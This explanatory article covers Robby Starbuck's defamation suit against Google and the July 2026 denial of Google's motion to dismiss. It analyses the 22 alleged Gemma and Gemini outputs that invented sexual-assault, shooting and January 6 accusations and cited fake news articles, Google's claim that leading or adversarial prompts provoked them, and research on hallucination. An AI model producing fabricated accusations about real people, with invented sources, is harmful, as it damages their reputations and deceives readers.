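# Google's Attempt to Dismiss Robby Starbuck's Defamation Suit over AI-Generated Accusations

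## What is the lawsuit, and what happened to Google's request to dismiss it?

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* is a defamation lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, filed in the Delaware Superior Court, a state trial court, on October 22, 2025. He alleges that Google's artificial intelligence models produced fabricated claims that he had committed crimes and sexual misconduct. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit on November 17, 2025, and Judge Meghan Adams denied the request on July 24, 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Her ruling lets Starbuck try to prove his allegations but does not decide whether they are true.

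The suit now proceeds to discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, Wulfsohn (2026) reported in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*, published by Fox News on the day of the ruling. News coverage since then has not reported a settlement, an appeal or a trial date.

### The parties, and the earlier suit against Meta

Starbuck lives in Tennessee and describes himself in his *Complaint* (2025) as a filmmaker, journalist and activist. He once directed music videos in Hollywood. According to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, he became widely known in 2024 for online campaigns against corporate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. He targeted brands with many conservative customers, such as Harley-Davidson, Tractor Supply and John Deere, and in some cases claimed credit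 when a company cut back its programs.

Google was the second technology company Starbuck sued over a chatbot. On April 29, 2025, he sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in the same Delaware court for more than $5 million. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) gives his account of how the dispute began. In August 2024, while he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson, a dealership posted a screenshot of text about him from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Starbuck says the chatbot falsely claimed, among other things, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, denied the Holocaust, and pleaded guilty to a crime. He says he was in Tennessee during the riot. He alleges that Meta left the problem alone for months after he reported it, then "fixed" it by removing his name from the chatbot's written answers. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs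 officer, publicly apologized and conceded that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Under the agreement, he became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to help reduce political bias and false statements in its models, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Meta would not tell Duffy whether it had paid Starbuck to settle or for his advice. The settlement produced no legal ruling, so neither Google nor Starbuck could cite it as precedent.

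By then Starbuck's lawyers had already sent Google legal notices, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, complaining that its AI tools were defaming him. His grievance dated from December 2023, when he found that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. But he is suing only over 22 statements that Google's models allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) blurs this distinction by reporting that the judge allowed claims about Bard to go forward, whereas Adams treats the Bard episode as background and lists only the 2025 statements as grounds for the suit.

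In Google's first public response, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a company spokesperson said that most of the allegations related to false outputs from Bard, which Google had addressed in 2023. That may be true of the earlier allegations, but it does not explain the 22 statements, which all date from at least a year and a half after Google retired the Bard name.

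Starbuck sued in Delaware because Google LLC is a Delaware company, although its headquarters are in California. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, and Claims Journal describes the state's courts as a go-to venue for politically charged defamation suits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is suing Fox News there for $787 million, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, is suing the podcaster Candace Owens there over what he calls a smear campaign against his wife. Starbuck is seeking more than $15 million in compensation, plus punitive damages, and wants a jury trial.

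### How a chatbot comes to produce a false accusation

The suit involves three Google product names, Bard, Gemini and Gemma. Google opened Bard to early users in March 2023. It announced Gemini, a more capable model, in December 2023 and renamed Bard to Gemini on February 8, 2024. Gemma is a family of smaller models that developers can download, although Starbuck's lawyers call it a chatbot. Adams uses "Google AI" for all of them unless the difference matters.

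All three are built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by prediction. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numerical settings until it estimates well which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. When a user types a prompt, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer (the output) is complete. The procedure does not require the model to look anything up. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025), an analysis of the Meta suit, contrasts generative models, which compose new text, with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which retrieve fixed answers.

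A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Models learn the form of news reports as well as their content, so a hallucination can include a realistic but fake headline, newspaper name, reporter's byline and web address. Starbuck alleges that this happened to him repeatedly. Developers can reduce hallucinations with further training, or by connecting the model to a search engine so that it works from actual pages, but they have not eliminated them. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor whom Parvini interviewed about the Meta suit, called prevention "an honestly difficult problem".

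Most chatbots choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and it is hard to reconstruct later what a particular user saw. Their answers also depend on the user's earlier messages, so leading questions can produce false statements. Google claims that Starbuck used such questions to provoke the outputs.

### What a defamation plaintiff must prove

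Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. Delaware courts break the claim into five elements, and a plaintiff must allege facts in support of each:

1. The statement has a defamatory character, meaning that it tends to lower the person in the eyes of others.
2. The defendant published it to a third party. "Publication" here has nothing to do with printing: communicating the statement to one other person is enough.
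3. The statement refers to the plaintiff.
4. The third party understood its defamatory character.
5. The plaintiff suffered injury.

Google did not dispute the first or the third at this stage. The statements name Starbuck and include claims that he was accused of raping a minor and that he shot a man in the leg. Google also did not contend that any of the statements are true.

Starbuck sued for defamation per se, a category that covers serious accusations such as a false charge of crime. Because these accusations are so serious, Delaware does not require the plaintiff to prove a specific financial loss. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not recognize the category. Google argued that Tennessee law should govern the case, which would have made the fifth element harder to satisfy.

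Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which is the hardest requirement for Starbuck to meet. The US Supreme Court set this rule for public officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) and extended it to other public figures in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The rule is meant to protect debate about people in public life, since speakers who feared ruinous damages for every honest mistake would say less. A private citizen suing in Tennessee can win by showing negligence, meaning carelessness in failing to find out the truth, but Starbuck must prove actual malice because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure.

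He must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases, where a plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. Because the rule comes from the First Amendment, it applies whichever state's law governs the rest of the case.

In a defamation suit against a newspaper, the court can ask what the reporter and editor knew when they ran the story. No Google employee wrote or read the 22 statements before the models produced them, so the question becomes what people at the company knew about the models' behavior and when. On the day Starbuck filed, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) said that much of the complaint could be a basis for liability if he could support it. The post gave particular weight to his claim that the false statements continued after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them.

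### Google's motion and Delaware's test for dismissal

A motion to dismiss asks the court to end a lawsuit at the start because the complaint, even if every allegation in it is true, gives no legal basis for a remedy. The defendant does not have to produce evidence, and the judge does not weigh any.

On November 17, 2025, Google moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming." Starbuck filed his opposition on December 22, and Google replied on January 19, 2026. Adams heard oral argument on March 3, took the matter under advisement on April 6 after receiving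 the transcript, and ruled on July 24.

Adams's ruling depends on how little a complaint has to contain in Delaware. A judge there must accept the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, credit even vague allegations if they give the other side notice of the claim, and draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favor. The judge may then dismiss the claim only if recovery is not "reasonably conceivable". Federal courts instead require a claim to be plausible. In a 2011 decision that Adams relies on, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that conceivability is close to possibility, while plausibility falls somewhere between possibility and probability.

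The difference between the two tests matters here because Starbuck's lawyers mention the two legal notices in the complaint but neither attach nor quote them. Adams writes that the court does not know which false statements, if any, the notices identified. A federal judge might have required facts making it likely that the notices covered the statements in the suit, but Adams needed only to find it possible.

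Under this test, a judge may still ignore bare conclusions and refuse to draw unreasonable inferences. Google relied on *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners* (2020), in which the same court found a defamation claim deficient because the plaintiff had recited the elements without supporting facts. Adams thought Starbuck's complaint was well above that level. Still, the standard is low by American measures. The summary of *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a recorded discussion between two law professors six days after the ruling, describes Delaware's pleading rules as "unusually permissive". Google's defeat is therefore weaker evidence of the strength of Starbuck's case than the same result in a federal court would have been.

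Google argued against the low standard, saying that defamation plaintiffs must meet a higher one than other plaintiffs do, even at this early stage. It cited two Delaware Superior Court decisions, *ShotSpotter v. VICE Media* (2022) and *Armenta v. G/O Media* (2024). In a long footnote, Adams traced the idea from *Armenta* back to *ShotSpotter*, and from there to two federal decisions in Washington, D.C.

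The more important of these was *Kahl v. Bureau of National Affairs* (2017), in which a federal appeals court wrote that judges should weed out weak defamation suits quickly, to give reporters and bloggers room to pursue the truth. But *Kahl* was an appeal about summary judgment, in which a court rules without a trial because the evidence after discovery leaves no factual dispute for a jury. The two Supreme Court cases it relied on were also past the dismissal stage, since one was an appeal from a summary judgment and the other from a jury's verdict. The second federal decision, *Fairbanks v. Roller* (2018), did concern a motion to dismiss, but the judge cited *Kahl* and applied the stricter federal rules. Adams knew of no Delaware decision that definitively sets a higher standard for defamation complaints, and she noted that the *ShotSpotter* court had restated the ordinary low one.

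She also corrected Google's lawyers, who had written repeatedly that Starbuck had to *plead* actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court requires him to *prove* it by such evidence, which he can do only after discovery. At the pleading stage, Delaware's rules allow a plaintiff to allege malice in general terms.

Her answer is persuasive on precedent, but it does not remove Google's underlying concern that a defendant with a good case may settle rather than pay for discovery. Volokh and Bambauer take up that concern when they ask whether suits like this one could expose AI companies to many costly lawsuits. A Delaware trial judge who applies the ordinary rule has little room to act on that concern.

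### The three arguments, and what the ruling left open

Google gave three reasons for dismissal. It argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not alleged who received the statements or in what circumstances. It argued that he had not shown actual malice, because he had alleged no facts showing that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. It also argued that Tennessee law required him to allege actual harm to recover damages, and that he had not done so adequately. Adams rejected all three arguments and denied the motion in its entirety.

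She took the facts from Starbuck's complaint and cautioned that she was not agreeing with his account. In her view, discovery is the place to test whether his allegations are accurate.

Adams also took no position on whether a defamation claim over an AI model's output is viable in what she called "murky waters". Google had assumed for this motion that such output can be defamatory, so she analyzed the case on that assumption. Google can still contest the point later. Its three arguments did not include Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for information provided by others, and she did not discuss it.

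Adams also left open whether Delaware or Tennessee law applies, because she concluded that the complaint survives under either. Nor did she decide the effect of the accuracy warnings that Google says it shows to users. They are not in the complaint, and she declined to assume what they said or who had seen them. Near the start of the opinion, she describes the case as "a new frontier for defamation law", but she resolves the motion on established principles.

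The most unusual unresolved issue is Starbuck's use of the chatbot's own output as evidence that Google designed it to harm him. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute in September, Clay Calvert (2026) highlights this theory of actual malice and repeats Judge Adams's description of it as "sensational." Adams let the theory stand for the time being because neither side had yet had any discovery.

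Google would ordinarily next file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, and the two sides would exchange evidence. Google could then ask for summary judgment. That request would be much harder for Starbuck to defeat than the request to dismiss, because he would need evidence, not just allegations.

Google was always unlikely to get an immediate appeal. A defendant in Delaware who wants to appeal before the final judgment must first apply to the trial court, normally within ten days, and needs exceptional circumstances. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Fox News Network, LLC v. Newsom* (2026), an order in Governor Newsom's defamation suit, shows how strictly judges apply this rule. Fox had lost its motion to dismiss in April and argued, among other things, that a reversal might end the whole case. The trial judge was not persuaded. In an earlier suit against Fox, the Superior Court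 had reasoned that accepting this argument would make appeals routine for most rulings of this kind. The Supreme Court agreed that Fox's appeal did not meet the standard and refused to hear it on August 6, 2026, thirteen days after Adams ruled against Google. By then, Google's ten days to apply had passed, unless the court had granted an extension.

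## What does Starbuck say Google's AI said about him?

Starbuck alleges that Google's models produced false claims about him for about two years, starting in October 2023. That date comes from one of Bard's answers. No court has yet examined the conversations, and Starbuck's complaint quotes only fragments of the outputs. Google does not contend that the 22 statements he is suing over are true. Starbuck says he has no criminal record and that nobody had accused him of rape, assault or stalking until the models generated the accusations.

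### Bard in 2023

Starbuck says he learned in December 2023 that Bard was describing him as an admirer of Richard Spencer, a well-known white supremacist. According to Bard, Starbuck had called Spencer a "brilliant intellectual", attended events that Spencer hosted, and later distanced himself from Spencer to improve his own image. Starbuck says he has never made a public statement about Spencer.

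When Starbuck asked for sources, Bard returned a list of links. It included articles from The Daily Beast, The New York Times and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, as well as videos, social media posts and two books. Starbuck says none of this material exists. Some links were dead, and others opened real websites that did not contain what Bard had described.

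Bard also generated "arguments for the death penalty for Robby Starbuck", citing his "hateful rhetoric" and the comfort his execution might bring to the families of his supposed victims. Starbuck sees political bias here, because Bard refused a similar request about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (AOC). When asked to argue that "AOC should be put to death for offending people", it explained why the prompt was unacceptable.

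This comparison is weak evidence of bias. The complaint does not give the prompt that led to the arguments about Starbuck, so readers cannot tell how similar the two requests were. It reports one answer for each person, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. It also says Bard based its arguments on the false description of Starbuck it had already generated. If that description was still in the conversation, it might explain the difference without political bias. A better test would send the same prompt many times in new conversations, changing only the name, and include politicians and activists from both sides.

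Starbuck cites the Bard outputs, along with the warnings he says he sent Google at the time, to argue that the company knew its models were generating false statements about him. He is not suing over those outputs. He also says the false statements never stopped, but the complaint describes no dated output between December 2023 and August 14, 2025. Adams remarked that the complaint leaves unclear what false information, if any, Google's models produced during much of that period.

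### The 22 statements

The statements that Starbuck is suing over appear in a list near the end of the complaint. Each has a date and a short description, but the list does not identify the model. Matching the dates and descriptions to the longer narrative earlier in the complaint gives this breakdown:

| Subject of the statement | Gemma | Gemini | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
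| Other abuse, or stalking | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Criminal record, a shooting, or danger to children | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The January 6 riot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| False claims of military service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |

One of the two unclear statements is about the shooting. The complaint attributes it only to "Google AI", a name it uses both for a division of the company and for its AI products in general. The other statement is dated August 20 and places Starbuck near the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The complaint's narrative has no entry for August 20, but it describes a very similar Gemma output from August 19. If the date is a mistake, Gemma produced 15 of the 22 statements.

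The Gemma statements run from August 14 to 21, starting two days after the second letter from Starbuck's lawyers. The Gemini statements run from August 26 to October 9.

The largest group of claims concerns sexual misconduct. On August 14, Gemma generated text stating that at least eight women had come forward against Starbuck and that some of his accusers had been minors at the time. The output named several of the women and stated that Los Angeles police were investigating. A week later, Gemma described a woman who had supposedly accused Starbuck of abusing her when she was a teenager in a youth group, filed a police report, and kept journal entries and therapy records. The same day, it described him as having worked in the adult film industry, where he had supposedly pressured performers and withheld their earnings. Gemini generated similar accusations involving other women, set at a concert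 in Nashville, at a recording session, and during his 2022 campaign for Congress. In Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck on why he sued Google*, Starbuck said the accusation of child rape was his breaking point.

Other statements described a history of violence at home and in earlier relationships. Gemma generated statements that a nanny had accused him of abuse and that an ex-wife had obtained a restraining order. Starbuck has married only once and is still married. Some of these inventions built on one another. On August 19, Gemma generated a statement that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order. It also produced an assessment that he posed an "unacceptable level of risk" to children, citing his "confirmed criminal record".

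The January 6 statements repeat an accusation that Meta's chatbot had produced a year earlier, though the Meta case otherwise seems to have involved largely different hallucinations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. One plausible explanation for the shared mistake is that both companies' models picked up a statistical link between conservative activists and the riot from their training text. That would weaken the claim that Google singled Starbuck out, at least for these four statements. But Starbuck says that other companies' chatbots, when asked about the accusations from Google's models, called them false and refused to repeat them.

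The complaint's list paraphrases the AI outputs and in places goes further than they did. According to one item, Gemma placed Starbuck "inside the Capitol building". In the complaint's narrative, Gemma's text described a photograph that seemed to show him in a doorway and added that he denied having gone in. Another item says he abused a teenager "in November 2023", but in the output that was the date of her supposed accusation. Adams copied that item word for word and marked it "sic". The outputs are still damaging falsehoods if the models produced them, but a jury would have to judge their actual wording, so Starbuck will need complete records of the conversations.

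Some of the most widely reported accusations are not among the 22 on the list. Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025) mentions one that linked Starbuck to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The complaint describes that output, in which Gemma placed him in the flight logs of Epstein's jet, but does not list it. The same is true of a claim that a Georgia grand jury had subpoenaed him over efforts to overturn the 2020 election.

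His lawyers' press release, Dhillon Law Group's *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google*, mentions a murder accusation in its headline, but the complaint gives it only a few words in a catch-all paragraph of further falsehoods. Starbuck, who was two years old in 1991, said in a video that the AI accused him of killing a Nashville man that year and confessing two decades later, according to Legal Insurrection's *Conservative Journalist Accuses Google of Defamation, Rigging AI to Boost Lies*.

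### The shooting of February 16, 2002

The last of the 22 statements is one of the easiest to disprove. According to the complaint, "Google AI" wrote on October 17, 2025, that Starbuck, "then 23 years old", had argued with a man named Michael Farris over a parking space in a Nashville parking lot on February 16, 2002, and shot him in the leg with a 9mm handgun. In this account, the police investigated, Starbuck was charged with felony aggravated assault with a deadly weapon, and he later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of reckless endangerment.

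Starbuck was born on February 27, 1989, so he was 12 on the day of the supposed shooting, eleven days before his 13th birthday.

The complaint calls the story "utterly false" but does not mention the problem with his age, which also affects other outputs. Gemini's output included an assault conviction from 2001, when he was 11 or 12. Gemma's described a former girlfriend accusing him of stalking her in 2003, when he was 13 or 14.

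The error fits the way language models write. Each detail is typical of a local crime report and follows naturally from what comes before it. A shooting leads to a felony charge, which often ends in a plea to something less serious, and 23 is an ordinary age for the defendant. A model can write all of this without comparing the date of the crime with Starbuck's date of birth. The result is consistent enough to convince a reader who does not know how old he is. Starbuck himself makes this point about the murder story in the Dhillon Law Group release.

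The complaint omits several facts that would help explain the output: which product generated it, what the prompt was, who typed the prompt, whether Michael Farris exists, and whether another man committed a similar crime that the model attached to Starbuck's name.

### Articles that nobody wrote

Many of the outputs cited sources that Starbuck says the models also invented. The most detailed example is an article supposedly published by The Wall Street Journal on November 29, 2023, under the headline "Robbie Starbuck, a Rising Star in Conservative Media, Faces Allegations of Sexual Misconduct", which misspells his first name. The output credited the article to Sarah Nassauer, a real Journal reporter. Nassauer later wrote the Journal's report on this lawsuit, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *Norins featured by The Wall Street Journal* (2025).

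The complaint says Google's models also named ten journalists at nine other news organizations, including Maggie Haberman of The New York Times, as having reported on the sexual allegations. They also listed six television shows and podcasts, some with conservative hosts, such as Glenn Beck and Matt Walsh, whose audiences might have dismissed a story from the Times. According to Legal Insurrection, Starbuck told his followers on X that the models had fabricated statements by Donald Trump, Elon Musk and JD Vance denouncing him. In his view, the purpose was to "launder trust with users".

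A reader who clicked on the links would usually have noticed a problem. Several links were dead, and one opened the general news page of Mediaite, a media news site. But some citations mixed real documents with invented ones. For the January 6 accusation, Gemma cited the congressional committee's report on the riot. That report exists, but Starbuck says it never mentions him.

One invented source, a Rolling Stone article, appears repeatedly. On August 14, Gemma cited it as support for claims of sexual harassment. The next day, it supposedly described Starbuck punching a woman in the face. By August 21, it supposedly covered work in adult films, illegal campaign tactics and the January 6 riot. In October, Gemini cited it as support for an alleged sexual assault in 2011. Because the article's supposed contents changed with the question, the models seem to have been making them up as they went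 along rather than drawing on a prepared file on Starbuck.

It is less clear how the article got from Gemma to Gemini. The complaint gives no title for it, so the two models may have invented separate articles and credited both to the same magazine, which is known for long investigations. Or the user may have mentioned the article in a prompt, which would have encouraged Gemini to supply its contents. The full conversations should show which happened.

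### Google's first public reply

Google first replied on the evening of the day Starbuck sued, saying that most of the claims concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023. Google spokesperson José Castañeda added that all language models hallucinate and that the company discloses the problem and works to reduce it. He also said that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

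The statement went out through a company social media account at 8:02 p.m., according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Castañeda also said that Google had tried to work with Starbuck's lawyers, and that an independent study, which he did not name, had found Google's language model to be the least biased.

Castañeda's point about Bard does not fit the 22 statements, and most of the complaint's factual narrative also concerns the 2025 outputs. PPC Land still accepted the reply and inferred that the disputed content came from an earlier generation of Google's AI. Castañeda may have replied before anyone at Google had studied the complaint, since the company told Fox Business that it still needed to review it. Starbuck's side was also imprecise, as the Dhillon Law Group release attributes the false claims to Gemini, although Gemma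 produced more than twice as many of the 22 statements.

Google gave Fox Business a fuller answer that came closer to the facts, saying that some of the allegations appeared to concern Gemma, which as a model for developers is "fundamentally different" from the Gemini app. It also said it could not reproduce the results in its consumer products, through which most people use its AI.

That answer could account for the 14 Gemma statements, but six others came from Gemini. The complaint does not say whether those six came from the consumer app or from AI Studio, Google's website where developers try out its models. Google failed to reproduce them in October, but that is limited evidence of what Gemini produced in August and September, because outputs vary and companies update their models.

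The day after Starbuck sued, Fox's reporters themselves asked Gemini whether he had been accused of crimes. Gemini's answer was that he had, but that the accusations were "primarily reported as false claims generated by Artificial Intelligence". News of the lawsuit had spread widely by then, so the answer is weak evidence of what Gemini would have produced a few weeks earlier.

Google also asked to see the prompts. Starbuck told Fox News that they were as simple as "give me a bio on Robby Starbuck" (*Conservative activist sues Google for defamation*).

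## Did Starbuck provoke the false statements?

Starbuck may have provoked some of the false statements. The public record does not show which of the 22 followed ordinary questions and which followed an effort to make the models fail, because the full conversations are not yet in evidence. This matters legally because people who invite a defamatory statement about themselves usually cannot sue over it. Even if Starbuck did provoke some of the statements, Google's models may also have been producing false accusations for ordinary users.

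### Google's claim and the reply

Google told the court that Starbuck had purposely misused its AI tools to make them hallucinate, Brittain reported. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), a critical commentary by the lawyer Richard Stevens, quotes parts of the brief. In them, Google's lawyers asked which service had produced the statements, "who was at the keyboard", and whether the user had asked leading or open-ended questions. They also asked whether the user wanted information or was "simply engaging in adversarial testing of the system". Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and AI developers routinely do it to their own models.

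Most of this lists things Google does not know or could not prove at that stage. Its firmest claim in these passages is that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the statements, which Google argued would "foreclose any claim for defamation". The phrase "at least some" allows that he may not have elicited others.

Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, called the argument victim blaming and accused Google of "hubris" for publishing lies about an innocent man and then holding him responsible for them. Stevens makes a similar objection and adds that people may never learn where, when or to whom a chatbot has defamed them. Both have a point that Google built the models, but in the remarks Brittain quotes, Baughman does not say who typed the prompts or what they were.

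The timing gives Google some grounds for suspicion. The Gemma statements began on August 14, 2025, two days after the second legal notice, when Starbuck had a clear reason to collect evidence. The timing would also fit if Starbuck was honestly checking whether Google had fixed the problem.

### What the complaint reveals about the questions

Starbuck describes at least part of the questioning behind five of the 22 statements:

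| Date in 2025 | Model | What the user asked | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Gemma | How many victims Starbuck has | At least eight women had come forward |
| August 15 | Gemma | To elaborate on a Rolling Stone article | He had punched a woman and thrown a lamp at her head |
| August 21 | Gemma | Whether he had been accused of sexual assault | A woman had accused him of abusing her as a teenager |
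| October 1 | Gemini | To elaborate on other women's allegations | Accounts from six women, four of them named |
| October 9 | Gemini | How old the alleged victims were | One of them was a minor |

The first question is leading because it presupposes that Starbuck has victims. The August 21 question raises the subject of sexual assault but leaves the answer open, and the correct answer was no. A parent, employer or journalist checking on someone might ask the same question.

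The other three questions asked for more detail about accusations that, by Starbuck's account, the model had already invented. Calling them provocation would be unfair if the model raised the accusations first. A user who reads that several women have accused a man of assault might naturally ask how old they were. But Starbuck's complaint does not give the question that led to the first accusation on August 14, so it does not show whether Gemma or the user introduced the subject.

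He also says that when the user pressed Gemma about the abuse claims that day, it generated an apology stating "I fabricated that information" and that no credible allegations existed. According to the complaint, Gemma generated the claim about eight women after this retraction. Anyone who had read the retraction had good reason to distrust the next answer, which suggests that the user was by then testing the model or documenting its errors.

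The episode also shows a weakness in the model. A retraction is only more generated text and does not change the numerical settings that produced the falsehood, so the model is just as likely to repeat it in a new conversation.

For the remaining 17 statements, the complaint does not describe any question. It also omits the model versions and their settings. The settings could matter because AI Studio lets a user write standing instructions for a model and adjust how random its answers are. Starbuck does not say how many attempts produced no false statement, or whether each statement came from a new conversation. He attributes the August 15 queries to "a third party", whom he does not identify, and rarely says who typed the others.

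Starbuck has said publicly that simple requests for a biography were enough to produce the false statements. The complaint neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it does not quote such a request for any of the 22 statements.

### How a model comes to invent an accusation

A language model can invent an accusation without anyone trying to trick it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) showed that a model's basic training leads to some false statements even if every document it learns from is accurate. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, a competitor of Google.

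Kalai and colleagues first distinguish facts that follow a pattern from facts that do not. A model can learn spelling because the same rules recur in millions of documents. A person's birthday follows no rule, so the model must have seen that date, preferably more than once. They calculate that after basic training, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

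The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, which the model has to sort using its own probabilities. The researchers show that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible wrong answers) − δ

δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after basic training. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, its error rate in sorting may be near one half. For every correct date there are 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny and the minimum error rate is close to 100%. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be a poor imitation of the text it learned from.

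A model can't infer from general patterns in language whether someone has been accused of a crime. Newspapers report accusations but seldom report that someone hasn't been accused, so a model may have been trained on thousands of articles about accusations against public figures and hardly any text saying that Starbuck hasn't been accused.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal because they award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of 1,000 questions. If it guesses every time, it will score about 100 points and give about 900 false answers. If it always says "I don't know", it will score zero. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

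The researchers tried this on Adam Kalai himself. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

A language model can be more likely to guess about a person when it recognizes the name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model declined by default to answer questions about people, but that recognizing a name suppressed this default. The suppression could occur even when the model lacked the fact in question, and the model would then guess. Starbuck fits this pattern well. He has run for Congress and received wide news coverage,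 but a small model such as Gemma may retain few details about him. Only a similar analysis of Gemma could show whether this happened.

Models were generating false accusations against real people before this dispute. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one ChatGPT output that accused a professor of sexual misconduct and cited a nonexistent article, and another that accused a mayor of bribery when he was the whistleblower. The mayor's case suggests that when real reports connect a person to a scandal, a model may reproduce the connection but reverse the person's role.

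### How much the wording of a question matters

The user's wording can make a false answer much more likely. When a question asks how many victims a man has, the natural continuation is a number. To answer correctly, the model has to reject the premise that he has victims, and current models often fail to do that.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured this on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They asked about each claim in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supported the claim and cited evidence. They tested several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without reasoning, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

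With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, averaged across all five wordings. The two Gemini models did best, at about 26% or 27%. With the strongest wording, the range across models rose to between 37% and 70%. Some of these failures were noncommittal answers rather than agreement. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400.

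The study supports Google's point that the form of a question changes the answer, and it covers the generation of Gemini that was current when the statements about Starbuck appeared. It does not measure how often Gemini invents crimes. The claims it used were not accusations against living people, and language models wrote most of the queries.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on users' own devices, also tested Gemma on 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist. The audited model invented answers to 69.1% of them, 42.7 percentage points more than Gemma, so Gemma invented answers to about 26%, or 29 questions. By the same calculation, the rates were about 13% for Meta's Llama and 7% for Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. Gemma was more prone to this error than these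 two competitors, which makes it harder to blame the questioner alone.

A reader gets little warning when a model has accepted a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares models' answers to 500 sound questions and 500 questions with false premises, all asked by real people on Reddit. The models answered both groups equally fluently. One model, when asked directly whether the premises were sound, gave average scores of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others, so it usually endorsed the false premises too.

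Once a false accusation appears in a conversation, a chatbot tends to add more. It normally processes the earlier messages again each time the user asks something new, including its own previous answers. If the first answer mentions a Rolling Stone article about abuse and the user asks for more detail, the model describes what the article supposedly says. It adds a victim, an injury and a thrown lamp because those details fit the conversation so far.

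Sathyanathan and colleagues saw errors build up in this way within single answers. They read 240 responses in which two non-Google models had supported false claims. The model's written reasoning showed uncertainty in 57% of these responses. In 82% of those uncertain responses, the model introduced small errors while assembling evidence, then built on them until it reached a confident, false conclusion. About 12% of the 240 responses contained wholly invented evidence, almost always after the user had asked for an article or report supporting the claim. This may help explain the fake news stories in Starbuck's case, if the user asked for sources.

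Gemma running on its own has no search engine, so it can produce a newspaper's name and a realistic link without checking that the page exists. Searching helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to models that retrieve documents.

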